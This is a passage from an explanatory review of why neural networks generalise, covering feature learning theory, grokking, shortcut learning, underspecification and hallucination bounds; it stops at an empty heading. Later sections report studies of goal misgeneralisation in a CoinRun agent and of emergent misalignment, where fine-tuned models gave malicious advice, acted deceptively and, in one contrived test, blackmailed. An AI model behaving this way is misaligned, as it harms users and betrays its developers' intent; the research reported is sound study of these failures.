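On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues found that lazy training did much worse than ordinary training. A wide version of VGG-11, a convolutional network, classified 89.7% of the test images correctly after ordinary training and 61.7% when a scale of ten million kept training lazy. A wide ResNet scored 91.0% and 56.7%. But the lazy networks got only 61.0% and 55.0% of their *training* images right, so most of this difference is optimisation error, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to badly conditioned linearised models. They also cite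 a method with random fixed features that reached 84.2% without data augmentation. Ordinary training beats that method by at most about seven percentage points.

### Targets that depend on a few directions

Theorists can prove larger advantages for targets that depend on only a few directions in a d-dimensional input space. A single-index target has the form g(u·x), so it depends only on the position of x along one direction u. A multi-index target depends on r such directions.

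The simplest single-index target is the output of a single neuron. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier results that a network with one hidden neuron learns such a target from about d log d examples. The corresponding kernel method still has substantial error at any sample size that is a fixed power of d. When inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a kernel method with between d^k and d^(k+1) examples learns roughly the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree k, but most neurons have parts of every degree.

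Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi proved in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) that a two-layer network needs about d²r + dr^p examples to learn a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions of its d-dimensional input, compared with d^p for kernel methods. With d = 100, r = 2 and p = 5, that is 23,200 examples instead of ten billion, ignoring constants.

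The proof uses a simplified form of training that subtracts the best linear fit from the labels, then takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights. Weight decay is set to cancel the random starting weights, leaving only the gradient. The gradient for each hidden unit is approximately a multiple of Hw, where w is the unit's starting weight vector and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. H contains only relevant directions, so after this step the hidden units respond mainly to those directions. The rest of training is regression on the new features. Retraining the output layer for a second task that uses the same r directions then takes only about r^p examples, however large d is.

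The result requires every relevant direction to appear in H. The target x₁x₂ meets this condition, but x₁x₂x₃ doesn't, because its second derivatives are x₁, x₂ and x₃, which average to zero. For targets that violate the condition, Damian and colleagues argue heuristically that gradient descent can need at least d^(p/2) examples.

These theorems assume inputs with no preferred direction, but most of the variation in a photograph is in its coarse patterns, which also largely determine the label. Ghorbani and colleagues show that kernel methods behave on such data as if the inputs had fewer dimensions. If d₀ of the d directions matter and the inputs vary R times as much along them as along the others, the effective dimension is the larger of d₀ and d/R². With d = 1,000 and d₀ = 10, raising R from 1 to 5 reduces the effective dimension from 1,000 to 40, and the number of examples needed to learn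 a quadratic target falls from about a million to about 1,600. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, kernels matched a two-layer network. When Ghorbani and colleagues added noise to the fine detail of the training and test images, accuracy fell for both, but much faster for the kernels.

### Staircases and isolated parities

Some targets provide clues that lead a network to the right features one at a time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of three unknown inputs among d, each +1 or −1:

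z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Any regression on fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either the product z₁z₂z₃ or the staircase function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, where d is the number of inputs. A two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to d. The hidden units learn z₁ first because it is correlated with the label. Once they respond to z₁, the term z₁z₂ gives a signal about z₂, and z₃ follows in the same way. In the product alone, no single input or pair of inputs is correlated with the label, so the network gets almost no signal until it combines all three.

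Abbe and colleagues proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, a target is learnable from about d examples only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. This condition is also sufficient, except in a negligible set of cases.

In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), the same three researchers extended the idea to larger jumps. They defined the leap of a function as, roughly, the largest number of new inputs that the network has to find at once, and conjectured that training time grows as d^max(leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors. They proved a version of this for one class of functions. For a parity of five inputs out of 50, the conjectured time is on the order of 50⁵, or 312 million, compared with 2,500 for a staircase that ends in the same product.

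This weakens the argument from parity. A network can represent the right feature with five units, but gradient descent may take as long to find it as a search through all 2,118,760 candidates. With clean labels, solving the parity as a set of linear equations modulo 2 is much faster. But gradient descent is only part of the difficulty. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) shows that, for single-index targets with normally distributed inputs, a modified gradient method needs nearly as few examples as is possible for any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data. For some of these targets, that is still on the order of d² examples.

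| Target | Examples for a network | Examples for regression on fixed features |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | About d log d | More than any fixed power of d |
| Polynomial of degree p in r directions, all visible in H | About d²r + dr^p | About d^p |
| Staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | About d | At least about d³ |
| Parity z₁z₂z₃ | More than about d | At least about d³ |

Feature learning therefore helps most when a target depends on a few directions and has simple parts that reveal them. Nobody has shown that photographs or text have this structure in the exact form the theorems require.

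### Strong patterns first

In the previous section, a network without nonlinearities learned a pattern of strength 4 well before one of strength 1. Such a network, called a deep linear network, multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. Simon and colleagues credit the classic analysis to Saxe and colleagues, who in 2014 solved the training of such networks for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and suitably aligned starting weights. The relation between inputs and outputs then splits into independent patterns. In a two-layer network, if s is the strength of a pattern in the data and a is how much of it the network has learned,

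da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor a makes growth slow at first and then rapid, and the factor s makes strong patterns grow faster. A pattern that starts at a₀ is half learned at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). Suppose label noise adds a false pattern of strength 0.2 to the earlier example, where everything starts at 0.001. By time 5, the network has learned 96% of the pattern with strength 1 but less than 4% of the false one, so stopping training then leaves out most of the noise.

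In lazy training, the factor 2a is nearly constant, so this ordering disappears, as in ordinary linear regression. Smaller starting weights and more layers strengthen the preference for strong patterns. This preference helps only if the strong patterns are the ones worth learning, since the network learns a rare but real pattern as late as noise of the same strength.

### Grokking

A network can also learn a complete algorithm. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, to fill in tables of operations such as addition modulo 97. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 = 3. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about its size or order only from the equations.

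In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising for 100,000 steps, then reached almost perfect accuracy at close to a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed jump grokking.

The delay depends on the amount of data. When networks were trained on about 25 to 30% of a table for combining permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With much more data, training and validation accuracy rose nearly together. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed to generalise. The networks never generalised on one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of its table.

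Modular addition extends XOR, which is addition modulo 2. Knowing one of the two numbers gives no information about the sum, so softmax regression on the raw symbols can do no better than guessing. For addition modulo 113, the regression's lowest possible loss is ln 113, or 4.73.

### The algorithm inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, and it began to generalise after about 10,000 passes over the data. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and reads off the answer. It does this at five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, where the number n becomes an angle of kn/113 of a full turn.

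The sum 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. The network finds it as follows:

1. At frequency 14, after dropping whole turns, 100 becomes an angle A of 140.2° and 50 becomes an angle B of 70.1°. The embedding, which converts symbols into lists of numbers, stores the cosine and sine of each angle: (−0.768, 0.640) for 100 and (0.341, 0.940) for 50.
2. The attention and hidden layers combine these four numbers using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are −0.864 and −0.504, the cosine and sine of 210.3°.
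3. For each possible answer c, with angle C, the output layer computes cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The answer 37 also has an angle of 210.3°, so it scores 1. But 45 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost exactly one full turn.
4. The network does the same at the other four frequencies and adds the scores. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 only 1.40. The closest wrong answers, 21 and 53, score 2.59.

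The output layer does ordinary softmax regression, since cos C and sin C are fixed weights for each answer C. Someone who knew the method could solve the task by supplying the cosine and sine of A + B at all 56 frequencies and fitting a regression on those 112 features. The network learned suitable features from the examples alone.

Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing parts of the network's output. The loss rose considerably when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

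They also tracked the algorithm during training and found that the sudden jump in accuracy came at the end of a gradual change. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies to fit the training data, while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss dropped only in the next stage, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

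*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the generalising circuit needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are, so with enough data weight decay favours the generalising circuit. Varma and colleagues correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if training continues on too small a dataset.

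Grokking may not always require weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues' division run grokked without weight decay. The two experiments also differed in the operation, the number of layers and the use of small batches, so comparing them does not show what took the place of weight decay in the division run.

### Delayed generalisation in simpler models

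The delay in grokking is, on its own, weak evidence that a network has learned an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in Gaussian processes and even in linear regression. They also induced it on algorithmic datasets by adding input dimensions of irrelevant information. They suggest that it can occur in any model whose search for a solution depends on both error and complexity.

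A network's starting weights also affect the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, link grokking to the size of the weights, because when the weights are large, the training loss can be low while the test loss is still high. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data.

These results make grokking look less like a special event in deep learning. They do not weaken the evidence for the addition algorithm, which comes from the weights and from Nanda and colleagues' interventions. But that evidence covers only small networks on a few exact tasks, and the analysis took much manual work.

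### Changing features without improving them

If learning features explains generalisation, one might expect networks whose features change more to generalise better. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) tested this by separating the strength of feature learning from its quality. They measured strength in several ways, including how far the neural tangent kernel moved during training. They measured quality as the test error of regression with the starting kernel minus the test error of the trained network.

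On a staircase function with eight terms and 30 inputs, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's with more than about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, their errors were comparable up to about 10,000 examples.

Göring and colleagues then compared networks trained on true and shuffled labels. On CIFAR-10, the kernel changed in much the same way in both cases, although only the true labels had a pattern that could generalise. On the staircase function, the kernel changed more with true labels once there were about 3,000 examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed that difference with little effect on the test error. Another measure, the number of last-layer features needed to account for most of the network's output, also did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones.

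This result is compatible with the case for feature learning, since Göring and colleagues credit learned features with the network's advantage over the kernel. But it rules out a simple version in which more change in the features means better generalisation, because a network can reshape its features just as thoroughly to fit noise. When they counted how many features it took to reproduce the *target function* instead of the network's own output, the count closely tracked the test error. That measure requires knowing the target function, as they did for the staircase, so it can't be used to predict how a network will do on a task where the target is unknown.

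The case for feature learning is also weaker for standard image datasets than for staircases and modular addition. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, computed a bound from a Gaussian process, which cannot capture feature learning. The bound still tracked the fall in test error with more data on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and correctly ranked the three datasets by difficulty.

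## The view that good test scores do not show which rule was learned

A network can reach a high test score by learning the rule its developers intended or a different rule that gives the same answers on the test set. Many rules fit any finite training set, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. A test set from the same source contains the same coincidences as the training set, so a rule that relies on them can score as well as one that doesn't, and the difference appears only when the data change.

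### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert published a theorem about what a learner can infer about unseen inputs from data alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, set it out for tasks with two labels and a finite number m of possible inputs. A learner A receives a sample S of n examples, with n smaller than m, and we count its mistakes only on inputs outside S. Let D be the distribution that produces the inputs and labels. If every possible D is equally likely, then for every learner

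E[ error of A(S) on inputs outside S ] = 1/2

where the average is over both D and S.

Three yes-or-no features give eight possible inputs. If the training set contains six of them, there are four ways to label the other two. Whatever a learner predicts for those two, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last, so its error averaged over the four labellings is 1/2. A learner that predicts the opposite of the pattern in the training data has the same average error.

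Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the uniform average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because it treats the label of each unseen input as a fresh coin toss. Nobody has reason to think that photographs or texts arise this way, so the theorem does not imply that all learners classify them equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker conclusion that the theorem does support, which is that no learner working from data alone succeeds in every situation, so each one needs an inductive bias. Wolpert later wrote in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that a learner generalises well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the real world.

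Another theorem with the same name concerns the worst case. Suppose there are twice as many possible inputs as training examples, all equally common. At least half of the inputs are then unseen, and under a random labelling the learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its average error is at least 1/4. For some labelling, its average error must be at least that high. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses this argument to prove that for every learner there is a task that some rule solves perfectly, but on which the learner's error is at least 10% with probability at least 1/10.

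Test scores are still useful under both theorems, because a large test set accurately measures a model's error on the source it was drawn from. But a good score does not guarantee low error on inputs that the source rarely or never produces.

### How logistic regression can learn the wrong rule

Suppose a picture has two features, the object's shape and its background, and the label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. In the training pictures, all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, so the shape feature is y and the background feature is 3y. A linear model with weights (w₁, w₂) and no bias term predicts w₁y + 3w₂y, so it fits the labels exactly whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0), which use only the shape, and (0, 1/3), which use only the background, both satisfy this condition, and both make no mistakes on new pictures from the same source.

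The minimum-norm solution must be a multiple of (1, 3), which gives w = (0.1, 0.3). Nine-tenths of the score on a training picture comes from the background. A cow on sand has the input (1, −3) and a score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model classifies it as a camel. In general, any weights that fit the training data exactly give this picture a score of 2w₁ − 1, which has the right sign only if w₁ is above 0.5.

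Logistic regression trained by gradient descent from zero makes the same mistake. Each gradient is a multiple of (1, 3), the maximum-margin direction, so the weights always have the form t(1, 3). When t = 0.5, the model gives each training picture a 99.3% probability of belonging to its true class, and gives the cow on sand a 98.2% probability of being a camel. Further training raises both probabilities.

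The failure can therefore occur without hidden layers. It comes from the preference for small weights, which made fitting noise harmless in the earlier example of benign overfitting. Here the background feature has larger values, so even a small weight on it has a large effect on the score. Rescaling the background to ±1 would make the minimum-norm solution (0.5, 0.5), and the cow on sand would score exactly zero.

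### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that does well on test data from the training source but fails on data that differ systematically from it. They trained a three-layer fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the objects appeared elsewhere.

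At least three rules fit the training pictures: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Such a network can easily use location by adding up the brightness in two corners and subtracting the brightness in the other two, which even logistic regression on the pixels could do. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would prevent it from taking this shortcut. Changing the architecture thus changes which rule the network learns, even when the data are the same.

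The paper also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. This shortcut helped predict pneumonia, so ignoring it would have lowered the test score, whereas in the stars and moons example a rule based on shape would have scored just as well.

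### Models that differ only in their random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same error on held-out data from the training source. This is a problem when those models behave differently elsewhere. One way to detect this problem is to retrain with only the random seed changed.

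In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on MNLI. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

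McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a challenge set designed to expose simple shortcuts. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, although guessing would score 50%. Most copies therefore relied heavily on the shortcut, but to very different degrees. Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that did well on such pairs and those that failed lay in separate basins of the loss, as described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

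D'Amour and colleagues ran similar tests on image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, 50 times on ImageNet, and fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, 30 times. The stress tests used ObjectNet, which contains images of familiar objects in unusual settings, and corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

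| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a run's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. But mean accuracy fell by much more than the spread between runs, so most of the failure was common to all of them. Repeating the training can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out, because every run may learn the same wrong rule, as logistic regression started from zero does in the cow example.

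The medical results are less dramatic. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed from each other more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. Across ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, accuracy varied more on some skin types than overall. Chance could explain most of that variation, though probably not for one type (p = 0.03).

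Simple models were underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Each model used a different selection of variants from groups that usually occur together. The models were about equally accurate for the British population they were fitted to, but their accuracy varied widely for people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was 0.135.

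### Goal misgeneralisation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions instead of from labelled examples. Its behaviour can make the learned rule easier to see, because an agent that heads skilfully for the wrong place has clearly learned something, though not the intended rule. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

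When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It could still handle the obstacles, so its skills had carried over to the new levels. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in training. The coin still had some effect on the agent, which missed it less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it acts competently but appears to pursue a different reward. They make "competently" precise by comparing how probable the agent's path through the game is, on average, for agents pursuing various reward functions and for a range of policies that pursue no goal. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and paths that are, on average, more probable for the reward-pursuing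 agents. The definition concerns behaviour, so it does not depend on whether the network represents a goal internally.

In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Neither choice was clearly right, because following colour and following shape both fit the training data. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, so it generalised by colour instead of shape.

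### Emergent misalignment

The rules in the examples so far are too narrow or rely on the wrong feature, but fine-tuning a language model can also have broader effects than anyone intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile preferences in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

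Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice on health, law, cars and other subjects. Asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Later replications used other models as well. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested four, with secure code as the control. A grading model scored their answers to eight open-ended prompts from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean better-aligned answers:

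| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code did not detectably lower any of the four models' accuracy on a broad knowledge test, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the result. However, training on secure code also lowered the Qwen models' alignment scores somewhat. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside those subjects.

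Wang and colleagues attribute the breadth to what the model learned before fine-tuning. Its pretraining text contains many kinds of characters, some malicious or sarcastic. Shifting towards such a character lowers the training loss by making bad advice more likely, but the character also behaves badly in other ways. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

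A related explanation is that the optimiser may favour one rule over another that also fits the data. "Give bad financial advice" and "be harmful in general" both fit a dataset of bad financial advice. According to *Follow the Gradient*, Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution had a lower loss and was more stable than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning-rate schedule to look for less harmful alternatives. No run behaved clearly better elsewhere at a similar or lower training loss, but other training methods might find such a solution.

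Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general switch to an evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the average fine-tuning prompt in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Rewriting the same fine-tuning content in a different format, such as medical advice written as code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

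These results suggest that emergent misalignment spreads partly by similarity, much as a training step in a kernel method mostly affects similar inputs. But Li and colleagues averaged answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each model, so predictions for single prompts may be less accurate. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may itself make harmful answers more likely. Distance can also help predict where misalignment will appear without explaining why harmfulness is what spreads.

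The size and persistence of the effect depend on details of the experiment. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code almost completely restored a misaligned GPT-4o. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a smaller model recover even faster, after 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates shift substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers. The broad effect has appeared in many experiments, but a single percentage is a poor measure of its size.

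### Diverse data and larger models

One reply to these cases is that better data would remove the problem. In the cow example, a single picture of a cow on sand is enough, because it adds the condition w₁ − 3w₂ = 1. The only exact fit is then (1, 0), which gives the background no weight. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

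However, the data must vary in a way that separates the possible rules. CoinRun already generated a new layout for every level, but the coin was still always at the right-hand end. Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more data alone doesn't remove shortcuts, because large datasets contain the same biases. Scale does help on average. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test in the table, though its accuracy varied more between runs on images with altered contrast.

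Mixing in ordinary data can also suppress emergent misalignment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), ordinary conversations made up half of the fine-tuning data, and only one of six models became noticeably misaligned. But this may hide the problem instead of removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the harmful data made models look normal on general tests, but they still misbehaved on prompts resembling the harmful training examples.

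Removing bad examples is not always enough either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. The model had been fine-tuned on answers written by another model, the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with ones from a different teacher removed both behaviours, but dropping the prompts did not. The researchers still don't know which properties of the data transfer the behaviours.

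### Similar solutions in different networks

Repeated training runs agree much more often than we would expect if training chose arbitrarily among all the rules that fit. On average, two of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies disagreed on 6.9% of the held-out MNLI examples, whereas two models with 84% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on at least 27%. Pairs of ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images, compared with at least 37% for independent errors, and pairs of BiT runs disagreed on only 6.4%.

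Differences in test scores can exaggerate how much repeated training runs differ in accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT-base on a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of the error on the whole distribution was only 0.21. Most of the variation came from the limited size of the test set. But for the larger BERT model, the estimated standard deviation on the whole distribution was 2.08 points, so repeated runs are not always equally accurate.

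Different fine-tuning datasets can also lead to similar internal changes. Soligo and colleagues found that models misaligned by different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same direction of misalignment in their internal activity. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

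The evidence counts against the idea that training picks a rule at random. But agreement between trained networks does not show that the shared rule is the intended one. Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong behaviour across several random seeds, and the copies trained by McCoy and colleagues agreed on most MNLI pairs but differed widely in how they handled swapped subjects and objects.

### Rules that are wrong only by intention

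When a model's rule fits all the data it received, whether the rule is wrong depends on which solution was intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder". Someone who wanted to sort pictures into grassland and desert would be satisfied with the weights (0.1, 0.3) and would count the shape-based rule as the shortcut. This differs from disagreement between labellers, because everyone may agree on the right answer for a cow on sand even though no one put such a picture in the training set.

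This reply implies that the failures are not evidence that the networks learned badly from their data, since the data did not distinguish the intended rule from the one they learned. But it also implies the main claim, that a score on similar data cannot show whether a model learned the intended rule. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend stating the required behaviour explicitly and testing for it. Developers of a retina classifier can do this by collecting pictures from a new camera. Testing a chatbot this way is much harder, because nobody can list in advance all the conversations that training on insecure code might affect.

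## Labels with no rule behind them: noise and arbitrary facts

A network trained on data with no usable pattern can only memorise them. Whether memorising helps depends on why the pattern is missing. The labels may be pure noise, assigned at random. They may be fixed facts that can't be inferred from other facts, such as strangers' birthdays. Or they may follow an exact rule that no efficient learner can find, as with encrypted messages.

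| Data | Bayes error | Does memorising an example help? | Could a learner predict new cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten class names, drawn afresh each time | 90% | No, the next draw is independent | No |
| Birthdays | 0% | Yes, if the same person comes up again | No |
| Decryption with a secret key | 0% | Yes, if the same encrypted message comes up again | In principle, but nobody knows an efficient method |

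### Estimating how many facts are missing

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday, from systematic ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a learner that knows how to compare numbers can work it out. They ask how often we should expect a language model to hallucinate, meaning state plausible falsehoods, about arbitrary facts when all its training text is true.

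The answer depends on how many facts the text leaves out, which we can estimate from the text. Suppose it contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't mention that person's birthday. The removed statement was a random draw from the source, so a new statement from that source should also have about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the text.

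This is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once to estimate the probability that the next draw will be something new. It works for any distribution, and its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n draws. The 20% is a share of statements, and the share of people mentioned only once may be much higher because famous people account for many statements each.

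### A floor on the error rate

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthdays of people drawn from the same source, and the model has memorised the answers to 80% of the questions. For the other 20%, it has no basis for choosing among the 365 dates, so a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that always answers therefore gets about 20% wrong, whatever its size or architecture.

A model could avoid these errors by saying less. In Kalai and Vempala's setting there are no questions, and the model simply produces statements, so it could repeat only the birthdays it has seen. They rule this out by requiring calibration. Among the statements to which a calibrated model gives probability z, the average probability in real text is also z. Such a model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text, and nearly all the unseen statements it could produce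 are false. With a probability of at least 99%, and under further assumptions, they prove that

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

This bound is informative when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, as with lunches. It is empty for birthdays, because 300/364 is already 0.82.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, obtained a tighter result that also covers questions and the answer "I don't know". They reduce the problem to classification. Half the examples are valid answers from the training source and half are random wrong answers, and the task is to tell them apart. A language model can serve as the classifier if we count an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/364. They prove that

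error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. For the 20% of questions about unseen people, no classifier can do better than a coin toss on average. That makes the misclassification rate at least about 10% overall, which gives an error rate of about 20%. There are two valid answers to each question, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points. With 100 million statements, the allowance for chance is another 1.5 points. The floor for a calibrated model is therefore 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that memorises what it has seen and guesses the rest, and its error rate would be at most 20.1%. With only a million statements, the allowance for chance is much larger and the floor drops to 7.7%.

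Ordinary training tends to make δ small. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the answers above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up lowers the cross-entropy, so δ is zero at a minimum of the loss. Logistic regression has a similar property. At the minimum of its loss, the gradient for the bias is zero, so the average predicted probability equals the share of positive labels in the training set.

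### Abstaining

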